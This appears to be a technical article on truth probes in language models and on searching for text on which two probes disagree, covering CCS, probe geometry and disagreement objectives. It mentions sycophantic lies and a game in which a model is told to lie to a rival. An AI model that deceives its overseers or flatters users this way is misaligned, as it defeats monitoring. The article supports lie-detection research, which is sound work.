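# Optimizing Input Text to Maximize Disagreement Between Two Truth Probes

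## Truth probes, and why it helps to find statements that divide them

A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity while the model processes a statement to label the statement true or false. Researchers build these probes because a model's output doesn't reliably reflect the information the model holds. Training on human text can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions, and training on human ratings can reward errors that raters miss.

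Several properties coincide with truth on statements that people find easy to label. For example, "Paris is in France" is true, most people would say it, and the two names often appear together in print. A probe that detected any one of these properties would label the sentence correctly, so two probes can agree on nearly all ordinary text and still detect different properties. To find out which one tracks truth, a researcher needs statements on which they give opposite answers. Optimizing input text to maximize disagreement is an automated search for such statements. A program scores a piece of text by how far the two probes diverge, changes the wording, and keeps the changes that widen the gap.

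### Tokens, layers, activations and gradients

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which uses the vectors from the layer below to compute a new one for every token position. The model uses the top layer's vectors to predict the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and position. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) centres its experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each.

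To capture a whole statement, a probe has to read an activation at the statement's end, because in models of this kind each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested which activations affect the model's verdict. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and also recorded the activations for the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the claim true. Then they copied single activations from the true version into the false one and measured how far the verdict moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". The activations over the statement's last word and its full stop were among those that moved it. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop, because activations over the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, with statements ending in "China" in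 one cluster whether true or false.

The gradient of a number that depends on the model's computation, such as a probe's output, is a list of slopes. Taken with respect to the embeddings, it gives how quickly that number would rise or fall if each entry of each embedding changed by a tiny amount. Standard software computes the full list in a single backward pass through the layers, so using gradients to improve an input is much faster than blind trial and error. Gradients apply directly to embeddings, which can change by tiny amounts, but only indirectly to tokens, because no token lies halfway between "France" and "Spain".

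### How researchers train a truth probe

Most truth probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. For an activation h, with weights w and constant b, the probe score is

s(h) = w · h + b

A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". The weights form a vector, and researchers call its direction in activation space a truth direction. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score s into a probability.

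The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression. A researcher collects statements with known labels, writes y = +1 for true and y = −1 for false, records the activations, and picks the w and b that minimize the average of

log(1 + e^(−y · s(h)))

over the whole set, usually with a small penalty on large weights. A confident wrong answer adds a lot to this sum and a confident right answer adds almost nothing.

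The standard score for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to check that probes find a direction the model has learned, rather than one created by training the probe. On statements about classes of animals, four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B. With random weights, the same kinds of probe reached only 0.50 to 0.58.

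A simpler method, which needs no optimization, sets w to the difference between the mean activation of the true statements and that of the false statements. Marks and Tegmark proposed this probe because logistic regression can tilt away from the direction a researcher wants. If truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as topic, lies along another that is not at right angles to it, topic affects any measurement taken along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel this effect, which separates the training statements more cleanly but leaves w out of line with the truth direction. In the difference of means, topic averages out, provided it varies independently of truth. In their tests the two methods classified about equally well, but intervening along the difference-of-means directions changed the model's outputs more. Two probes trained on the same labels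 can therefore classify about equally well and still point in different directions.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), does without labels. It starts from a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes the question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one version is true. The method records an activation for each and subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the final word. It then trains a linear probe that assigns the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and minimizes the average over all pairs of

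(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could minimize that term by giving 0.5 to every statement, but the right-hand term rules this out by pushing one of the two probabilities toward zero.

This formula doesn't distinguish true from false. CCS sorts statements into two groups, and someone has to decide afterwards which group to label true. Burns and colleagues chose the labeling that gave the higher accuracy. This matters when comparing probes, because two CCS probes that are identical except for opposite signs would disagree about every statement.

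On ten datasets, averaged over five models of the time, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tested misleading prompts, which put wrongly answered questions before the real one. These prompts lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, one of the models, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe was not just copying the model's output.

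### How many truth-like features does a model hold?

Collin Burns, the lead author, argued in 2022 that this approach might also work on models that know more than people do. Representing "what a human would say" helps a model predict human writing, and representing "what is actually true" may also help a sufficiently capable model. A model would gain little from computing, for every sentence, whether a particular celebrity would agree. Few other properties obey the logic of negation, so Burns expected a CCS-style search to find only a handful of candidates. A researcher could list them by finding one, then searching for another uncorrelated with it, and so on.

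The next step is to pick the right candidate from the list. Burns measured this work in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-no question that halves the number of candidates. Burns guessed that it would take 1 to 3 bits, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, would make little difference. If only "what a human would say" and "what is true" were left, one bit would be enough. Burns suggested getting it from questions too hard for any human, on which the "what a human would say" feature should be near 50/50 while the truth feature gives a confident answer. A trusted label on a statement where the two features give opposite answers would supply the same bit more directly.

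This was explicitly a conjecture about future models. Burns suspected that the models of 2022 held only something like "what a human would say".

The main objection is that consistency under negation barely narrows the set of possible probes. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve a perfect CCS score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions a fruit. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it lacks it, and define a probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the formula are 0.

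The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They took film reviews, added the word "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest, and used CCS to try to recover whether each review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the trained probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, each review came with a remark such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with Alice's view assigned at random. The probes classified the texts by Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is close to the case Burns worried about, since Alice's opinion is a version of what a human would say.

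In a companion post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also disputed that there is a short list of candidates. They expected capable models to simulate many other agents and to store those agents' knowledge in much the same form as the models' own. There would then be too many candidates to check one by one, and some might appear only under particular prompts. They admitted they had no solid evidence for this. They had tried to show CCS recovering the mistaken beliefs of people with a given political stance, but got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes.

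In a 2023 post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger reported running CCS repeatedly on the same data, forcing each new probe to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy declined only slightly across twenty rounds; on UnifiedQA, ruling out the original direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Sums of these directions often worked too, which led Roger to estimate that a researcher would need at least 20 bits of information to choose among them. However, removing a single direction, the difference of means, from the activations reduced both CCS and labelled training to guesswork. All twenty probes therefore seem to have drawn on overlapping information, although a reader replied that artificial data can behave the same way because of linear algebra alone.

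Counting directions therefore cannot settle the dispute between Burns and the critics. Twenty perpendicular probes are effectively one candidate if they agree on every statement anyone would write, but even two probes with very similar accuracy are separate candidates if they disagree on an important class of statements. We can tell these cases apart by looking for statements on which the probes disagree.

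Later methods list the candidates more systematically but do not choose among them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalizes activations cluster by cluster, which reduces the influence of prominent but irrelevant features such as an added word. It does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge the model attributes to somebody else. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces the CCS search with a calculation that returns a full set of perpendicular directions, each with a score for how consistently it separates statements from their negations. If several directions score well, the researcher at least knows that there is more than one candidate feature.

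### How far real probes differ

The obvious way to compare two linear probes is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on seven sets of questions, on topics including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. Only closely related tasks had much higher cosines, such as the trivia collections TriviaQA and NQ, at above 0.7. The probes that worked on each other's questions were also the ones with similar directions.

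The title overstates the results. In the model's 3,584-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 is evidence that the probes have a good deal in common. These probes classified the model's own answers as correct or incorrect, which is a different task from classifying statements that someone else wrote.

The plain cosine can mislead in any case. Activations from real text vary along relatively few directions, and a disagreement between two weight vectors along a direction in which nothing varies makes no difference to their answers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, corrected for this by weighting the comparison with Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

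(w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √((w₁ᵀ Σ w₁)(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores across the test statements. It predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one kind of truth would work on another (R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the plain cosine). Ying and colleagues estimate that their data has fewer than 100 effective dimensions, in a space of 8,192. Two probes can therefore be quite different vectors and still agree on nearly all ordinary text, because their differences lie along directions in which the model's activations barely vary on such text. A search might reveal whether unusual but sensible text could produce more variation in those directions.

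Ying and colleagues also found evidence for both sides of the argument about universal truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B they extracted several perpendicular directions that each worked across all the domains they tested, as well as directions that worked in only one domain. The best of the general directions ranged from 85% accuracy on logical claims to 100% on a test about insider trading. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth, such as definitions, facts and events in fiction, transferred well to one another but barely beat chance on sycophantic lies (AUROC about 0.55), in which the model abandons its original answer to match what the user claims to believe. A probe trained on all the domains together handled the sycophantic lies too. Without such joint training, sycophantic lies are a good place to look for statements on which a factual probe and a sycophancy probe disagree.

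Negation divides probes more sharply. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they ranked nearly all the false statements as more likely to be true than the true ones. This problem disappeared by the middle layers.

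The reversal makes sense if the activations contain two directions, one that tracks truth in general and another that tracks it for affirmative sentences but flips when a "not" appears. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general one for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated in later layers. Marks and Tegmark had earlier suggested close association as a candidate for a feature that flips. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not the sentence says that Beijing is in China. A related candidate is the probability of the text. For the statements about cities in their collection, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85, while for the negated versions the correlation was −0.63.

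More capable models tend to represent truth more consistently. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested each on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. This was a low bar, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. Marks and Tegmark saw the same trend in pairs of statements such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". The true and false cases separated in opposite directions in a model with 13 billion parameters, but in a common direction in one with 70 billion. A researcher who reads the middle layers of a strong model should expect probes to agree more often and statements that divide them to be harder to find.

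Some differences remain in large models. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared directions for "is true" with directions for "is false", averaged over 16 models, and found that they are not exact opposites. So even choosing to detect falsehood instead of truth can produce a different probe.

An experiment on Llama 3.3 70B compared rough counterparts of Burns's two candidates, what is true and what a human would say. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) collected false statements that historical figures would have accepted and others on similar topics that they would have rejected. Darwin, for example, might have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. A linear probe for endorsement told the two kinds apart with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth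 probe's, with a cosine of −0.003. The truth probe gave both kinds low scores, −1.10 for the accepted falsehoods and −0.97 for the rejected ones, against +0.41 for statements that were true then and remain true. At least in this model, what people of a period would endorse and what is true are separate features. The endorsement probe is an imperfect stand-in for "what a human would say" today, because it learned only from false statements and the supposed opinions of historical figures.

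The clearest case of two probes that pass the same test and then contradict each other comes from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026). The paper sets up a game in which a prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the bit, using only ally conversations. The true bit and the answer the game calls for differ in rival conversations but are always the same in ally conversations, so the training labels cannot show which of them a probe has learned.

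For one version of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that version with a probe carried over from a reference version. Both classified new ally conversations with 100% accuracy, but on the same set of rival conversations their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986. The probe with the AUROC of 0.080 had the bit almost entirely backwards, and more testing on ally conversations would not have exposed this. Jayabahu notes that the prompt states the bit outright, so the better probe may be reading a stored copy of the input rather than a judgement about truth.

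The layer being probed also matters in this game. In many of Jayabahu's models, the ally-trained probes read the true bit correctly in earlier layers and read it as its opposite only in later ones. This fits *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), in which probes on the middle layers recovered the right answer even in contexts where the model had been trained to output a wrong one.

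### Which pairs need a search

Ordinary text is enough to divide some pairs of probes. A sentence with "not" in it reveals an early-layer probe that learned only from affirmative statements, and outdated scientific claims separate a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks the opinion of an earlier age. A researcher who suspects such a difference can write the sentences by hand, or run existing text through the model and keep the sentences on which the probes disagree.

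Other pairs of probes come with no such hint. Two of Roger's twenty perpendicular probes might differ on some recognizable class of statements or on none, and their similar accuracies don't show which. The same is true of a logistic-regression probe and a difference-of-means probe trained on the same labels. Jayabahu could design the dividing cases because the two readings of the label were clear in advance from the structure of the game. Nobody has that knowledge for an arbitrary pair of probes, and the statements that would supply it may be too rare to find by reading, so an automatic search for them could be worthwhile.

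A single query of preprints from 2025 onward found no published experiment that runs such a search against two truth probes, though it could easily have missed one. Jayabahu's trials come closest, but they were designed deliberately rather than found by a search. In related work, researchers have used the same kinds of optimizer to target other directions inside language models, or have built sentences on which two whole language models disagree.

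## Turning disagreement into a number to maximize

A search program compares thousands of slightly different wordings, so it needs a formula, called the disagreement objective, to score each one. The score should be highest when the two probes, A and B, give clearly opposite answers. Several simple formulas seem to fit that description, but they give their highest scores to different statements, and the most obvious one can lead the search to text that both probes label true.

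### Three candidate formulas

Let s_A and s_B be a statement's scores on probes A and B, each measured in standard deviations of that probe's scores on ordinary statements. Suppose we want a statement that A labels true and B labels false. The simplest objective is the score difference, s_A − s_B. A second option is to convert the scores to probabilities with the logistic function σ and use the probability difference, σ(s_A) − σ(s_B). A third is min(s_A, −s_B), which is positive only when s_A is positive and s_B is negative. It then equals the smaller of the two margins, where a margin is a score's distance from zero.

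This table applies the formulas to invented scores for three statements:

| Statement | s_A | s_B | s_A − s_B | σ(s_A) − σ(s_B) | min(s_A, −s_B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1.5 | **3.5** | 0.18 | −1.5 |
| Y | 3 | −0.2 | 3.2 | **0.50** | 0.2 |
| Z | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.46 | **1** |

Each formula ranks a different statement highest. The score difference is highest for X, which both probes label true, though A does so more confidently. The probability difference is highest for Y. The probes disagree about Y, but B's score is so close to zero that a small change in B's constant would flip its label. The minimum is highest for Z, where the probes give opposite labels and neither score is close to zero.

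A probability difference above 0.5 guarantees that the probes give opposite answers, because if they gave the same label, both probabilities would be on the same side of 0.5 and differ by less than 0.5. However, σ flattens out at extreme scores. A small change in the score changes the probability by a quarter as much near a score of 0, but by only about 1/150 as much near a score of 5. A search that starts from a statement both probes confidently label true therefore gets almost no gradient for lowering B's score.

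### Why the score difference overlooks agreement

If both probes are linear and read the same activation h, then

s_A − s_B = (w_A − w_B) · h + (b_A − b_B)

Maximizing the score difference therefore means finding text whose activation lies far along a single direction, w_A − w_B. Existing optimizers that push activations along one direction would work here unchanged.

An activation's position along the difference direction doesn't determine whether the two probes' scores have opposite signs. Suppose activations have just two numbers, with w_A = (1, 0.5), w_B = (1, −0.5) and both constants zero. The difference direction is (0, 1), so the score difference equals the second number. The activation (0, 2) gives scores of 1 and −1, which are opposite answers. The activation (3, 2) gives scores of 4 and 2, so both probes label the statement true. The score difference is 2 in both cases, so a search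 that maximizes it would rank the two activations equally.

The minimum avoids this problem, as an equivalent way of writing it makes clear:

min(s_A, −s_B) = (s_A − s_B)/2 − |s_A + s_B|/2

This is half the difference between the two scores, minus a penalty equal to the absolute value of their average. Statement X has the largest difference in the table, but its average score is 3.25, so the result is 1.75 − 3.25 = −1.5.

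The minimum is awkward to optimize, however, because it depends on only one probe at a time. Suppose a search has reached Z, with scores of 1 and −1, and tries a change of wording that moves them to 1.5 and −0.9. A gains much more than B loses, yet the minimum falls from 1 to 0.9 and the search rejects the change. A smooth version of the minimum is more forgiving:

−log(e^(−s_A) + e^(s_B))

This rises from 0.31 to 0.46 for the same change, and it still ranks Z above Y and Y above X.

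Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used a smooth minimum of this kind to create images on which two image classifiers disagree. Their score for an image was high only if one classifier detected, say, a 7 and no 3 while the other detected a 3 and no 7. This required a minimum over four quantities. Truth probes need only two, because "false" is the absence of "true". They started from random noise, changed the pixels along the gradient, and counted an image as controversial if the smallest of the four probabilities reached 0.75. For truth probes with well-calibrated probabilities, the same threshold would require A to give at least a 75% chance of "true" and B at least a 75% chance of "false".

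### Rewarding balance between two targets

Work on feature visualization in language models has produced a different compromise between the sum and the minimum. In feature visualization, researchers optimize a prompt to produce a strong response along one direction in a model's activations, then read the prompt to learn what the direction represents. The directions usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large dictionary.

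Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, wanted one prompt that activated two such features in GPT-2 Small. They tried the sum, the minimum and the maximum of the two activations, and settled on an "L0.1 norm". For activations a and b that are zero or more, it is

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

Raising numbers to the power 0.1 shrinks large ones far more than small ones, so for a given sum, the formula gives a higher result when the two activations are closer together. Among pairs that sum to 10, activations of 5 and 5 give 5,120, 9 and 1 give about 3,260, and 10 and 0 give 10.

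Before applying the norm, they added an offset to each activation and replaced any result that was still negative with zero. Without the offset, a feature with a negative activation would contribute nothing and have no gradient. The cut-off at zero stops one very negative activation from ruling out an otherwise promising prompt.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, used the same norm with a newer optimizer on Gemma 2 2B. When they combined a feature for the Marvel films with one for magnets, the optimized prompt included "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character). They gave three example pairs in a brief demonstration and did not report a success rate.

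To use the norm on truth probes, a researcher would set a = s_A and b = −s_B. The offset then matters because −s_B is negative on most true statements. With an offset of 3, the norm ranks Y first, Z second and X last. With an offset of 30, it ranks X first, the same error as with the score difference. A large offset brings the ratio of the two targets close to 1, so the norm behaves like a plain sum, which here is the score difference, s_A − s_B. The smooth minimum has no offset, and it seems the safer choice for probes whose zero point is meaningful.

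Both projects also found pairs of features that were hard or impossible to activate together. Cardoso and colleagues failed on pairs whose patterns exclude each other, such as two features that each respond to a narrow set of words but must be active at the same position. Shabalin and colleagues paired a feature for legalization with one for Wonder Woman. After a few minutes of writing by hand, they produced "If cannabis was legalized Wonder-weed", in which one feature responded to "weed" and the other to "Wonder-", but they couldn't get both to respond to the same token. Optimization achieved this only with a very low weight on fluency, and neither feature reached its maximum.

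Two good truth probes are close to this worst case. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, then the two targets, s_A and −s_B, have a correlation of −ρ, so on ordinary text whatever raises one nearly always lowers the other. A failed search is therefore hard to interpret. There may be no controversial input to find, which Golan and colleagues note is the case when two classifiers assign exactly the same inputs to each class, or the optimizer may have got stuck.

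### Putting the probes on the same scale

All these formulas compare s_A with s_B, which makes sense only if the scores are on the same scale. Raw scores aren't, because they depend on the length of each probe's weight vector. That length depends on how strongly training penalized large weights for a logistic-regression probe, and on how far apart the true and false activations are for a difference-of-means probe.

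Suppose A's raw scores have a standard deviation of 10 on ordinary statements and B's have a standard deviation of 1. A statement with raw scores of 20 and 2 is two standard deviations above zero for both probes, so they agree completely, yet the raw difference is 18. Maximizing that difference would mostly find statements that A scores highly, regardless of B's scores. The raw minimum has the opposite bias, because for almost any statement that A labels true, A's score is so large that B's score alone determines the minimum.

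Dividing each score by its standard deviation removes both problems. It also changes the direction of the score difference from w_A − w_B to w_A/d_A − w_B/d_B, where d_A and d_B are the two standard deviations. The division doesn't move zero, which matters because zero separates "true" from "false". A difference-of-means probe doesn't come with a constant term, so the researcher has to choose one, for example by setting zero halfway between the average true score and the average false score.

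Even after standardization, a truth probe's scores need to be calibrated before σ(s) can be read as the probability that a statement is true. Golan and colleagues calibrated their image classifiers, which were typically overconfident, by rescaling each one's outputs to match how often it was right on ordinary test images.

The sign of each probe also has to be right. If someone labels a CCS probe's two groups the wrong way round, the search will return ordinary sentences. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes the general point that a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every input even though they rely on the same features.

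### Searching in both orders

The search described so far finds statements that A labels true and B labels false. Finding the reverse takes a separate search with A and B swapped in the formula. Maximizing the absolute difference |s_A − s_B| would not replace the two searches, because whichever probe scored the starting text higher would tend to stay higher throughout the run.

Running the search in both orders helps distinguish a difference in the probes' constants from a difference in what they detect. Suppose two probes have identical weights, but A's scores are always 0.6 higher than B's. Some statements get a positive score from A and a negative one from B, with margins of up to 0.3 each, but no statement does the reverse. If a search succeeds in only one order, and only with small margins, the likely cause is that one probe has a lower threshold for "true". A shifted threshold can't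 explain strong disagreements in both orders.

The second reason is that the people who label the results may be biased. Someone who tends to call odd-looking sentences false will favour B on statements from the first search and A on those from the second. With equal numbers of statements from each search, the bias largely cancels. Golan and colleagues covered both orders by attempting 90 images for each pair of digit classifiers, one for every ordered pair of different digits.

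### Probes that read different activations

The two probes may read different layers, say A at layer 12 and B at layer 24. The score difference is then still a single number with a gradient, though it is no longer a projection of one activation on w_A − w_B. One backward pass from layer 24 to the embeddings can collect the contributions of both probes, so the search hardly changes.

Disagreement between probes at different layers is harder to interpret, since it may arise only because the model hasn't finished its computation at the earlier layer. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) found in *How Context Shapes Truth* that probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset they tried. Jayabahu ran a version of the secret-bit game in which the prompt doesn't state the bit, so the model has to infer it by comparing two quantities, such as the number of items in two queues.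 In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both ally and rival conversations did no better than chance up to layer 16, then rose to an AUROC of 1.0 in later layers. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. Probes at layers 12 and 24 would therefore disagree on about half of the inferred bits, even if both were trained on the same labels.

The cleanest way to test which training method finds truth is to put both probes at the same layer. Another option is to treat the layer as unknown and average over it. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) did this in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* when they designed sets of face images to compare six neural networks as models of human perception. Their objective rewarded image sets for distinguishing the networks from each other, but not for distinguishing neighbouring layers of the same network.

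Probes trained on pairs, as in CCS, need a further change. The CCS verdict on a question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For a search, a better score is

s = (s(h⁺) − s(h⁻))/2

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the "Yes" and "No" versions of the question, after subtracting the averages from the original training set. This score doesn't flatten out at the extremes, and the probe's constant cancels. The model has to process two texts for every candidate, and any edit to the question has to appear in both. That is easy when only the final answer differs. It is much harder with free-standing statements, where the program would have to write a new correct negation after every edit.

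### How rare disagreement is on ordinary text

Whether a search is worth the trouble depends on how often ordinary text already divides the probes. A simple model gives a baseline. Assume that the two scores are jointly Gaussian (both follow bell curves, and so does any weighted sum of them), with means of zero, standard deviations of one and a correlation of ρ. Then we can write

s_A = g
s_B = ρg + √(1 − ρ²) g′

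where g and g′ are independent standard Gaussian variables. Picture (g, g′) as a random point in the plane. Its direction from the origin is equally likely to be any angle. The sign of s_A depends on which side of one line through the origin the point falls, and the sign of s_B on which side of another. The angle between the lines is arccos(ρ), so the signs differ exactly when the point lands in one of the two opposite wedges between them. Together the wedges take up 2·arccos(ρ) of the full 2π, which gives

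P(opposite signs) = arccos(ρ)/π

This is Sheppard's formula from 1899, and the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) prove it the same way. It implies that even two probes with a correlation of 0.9 should give opposite answers on about 14% of statements.

Most of these disagreements are useless because the scores are close to zero. Suppose the researcher wants A's score to be at least 1 and B's to be at most −1. The difference between the scores must then be at least 2. This difference has a variance of 2(1 − ρ), so at a correlation of 0.9 its standard deviation is 0.447, and 2 is 4.47 standard deviations above the mean. Fewer than 4 statements in a million have a difference that large. At a correlation of 0.99, 2 is 14.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of a difference that large is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

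These figures are upper limits, because the average score also has to be close to zero. The exact probability is a Gaussian quadrant probability, which *On the Approximability of Max-Cut on 3-Colorable Graphs* (2026) defines for any pair of thresholds. Numerical integration gives the values in the right-hand column:

| Correlation | Opposite answers | s_A above 1 and s_B below −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
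| 0.95 | 10% | 2.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |

A researcher can estimate ρ from the probes' scores on a sample of text, or use the weighted cosine of Ying and colleagues to estimate it from the probes' weights and the covariance of the activations.

Real text differs from this model in some ways that raise these numbers and others that lower them. A good probe's scores form two clusters, one for true statements and one for false, rather than a single bell curve. Suppose both probes give true statements an average score of 0.95 and false ones −0.95, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.31. The correlation is still about 0.9, but the clusters barely reach zero, so the probes give opposite answers on only about 0.2% of statements, compared with 14% under the single bell curve.

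Unusual kinds of text have the opposite effect. Suppose two probes correlate at 0.99 except on one sentence in 10,000, where A's score is 1 and B's is −1. The overall correlation drops only to 0.9898, which nobody would notice. But strong disagreements now occur once in 10,000 sentences, whereas under the Gaussian model they would be too rare to ever observe.

Jayabahu's results resemble this second case. The two probes that contradicted each other on rival conversations had the largest gap of any pair across 14 versions of the prompt. Probes trained separately for each version had AUROCs on rival conversations from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe carried over from a reference prompt stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. So the same two training procedures can produce probes that agree under one prompt and contradict each other under another.

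Ying and colleagues found an even clearer exception when they trained a probe on true and false statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. In that setting, a true statement counts as a lie because it breaks the user's expectation. On ordinary statements, the probe's AUROC was about 0.28, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. Its disagreements with an ordinary truth probe can therefore be found without an optimizer.

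The Gaussian figures are most useful as a baseline. If a sample of text contains far more strong disagreements than the table predicts, the probes probably differ on some recognizable kind of statement, and reading the examples may show which kind. The figures don't measure how hard a search would be, since an optimizer doesn't draw sentences at random.

### What a label is worth

The purpose of finding a dividing statement is to have someone label it, and information theory can put a value on that label. Suppose exactly one of the probes tracks truth and each is equally likely to be the one. For a given statement, A gives a probability a of "true" and B gives b. If A is the right probe, the label will be "true" with probability a; if B is, with probability b. The expected information from the label, in bits, is

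H((a + b)/2) − ½H(a) − ½H(b)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome. The formula takes the uncertainty about the label before we know which probe is right, and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if we did know.

If the probes give 0.9 and 0.1, the label provides 0.53 bits, just over half the bit needed to choose between them. If they give 0.6 and 0.4, it provides only 0.03 bits, although their answers are still opposite. At 0.9 and 0.1, each label that matches A's answer multiplies the odds in A's favour by nine. Passing odds of 99 to 1 takes nearly four labels on average, allowing for the occasional label that goes the other way. At 0.6 and 0.4, it takes about 60.

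Labeling mistakes make a label less informative. If the labeler is wrong 10% of the time, a label for a statement the probes score at 0.9 and 0.1 provides 0.32 bits instead of 0.53. If the statement is so obscure that the labeler can only guess, the label provides no information. An objective that ignores whether people can judge the text may therefore produce statements with large margins between the probes but uninformative labels.

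By this measure, the minimum is not always the best objective. If the scores in the first table are well calibrated, a label would be worth 0.08 bits for X, 0.25 for Y and 0.16 for Z. Y ranks first because A gives it a 95% probability of being true, so a label of "false" would be strong evidence against A, though a label of "true" would be much less informative. But these values depend on the exact probabilities, and probabilities calibrated on ordinary statements may be wrong on the strange text a search produces. The minimum only requires the signs and rough sizes of the scores to be right. It would be sensible to search with the smooth minimum, then use the information formula to decide which results to label first.

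### Older methods built on the same idea

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have long chosen data on which their models disagree. Query by committee, a method from the early 1990s, keeps several models that all fit the labels collected so far and selects for labeling the example on which they disagree most. Lee and colleagues used a more recent, related method on classifiers whose training data was consistent with more than one rule. If every training photo of a cow has grass behind it and every photo of a camel has sand, a classifier can score perfectly by recognizing either the animal or the background. A single labeled photo of a cow in a desert is enough to show which one it uses.

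Their method trains several classifiers that fit the training data but make nearly independent predictions on a pool of unlabeled examples. It then ranks these examples by the total difference between the classifiers' predictions and selects the top ones for labeling. On tasks where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, four labels chosen this way gave better results than two methods that used 128 labels for further training. Part of that advantage arises because picking one of a few finished classifiers takes less information than retraining one, but choosing between two finished truth probes is the same easier task.

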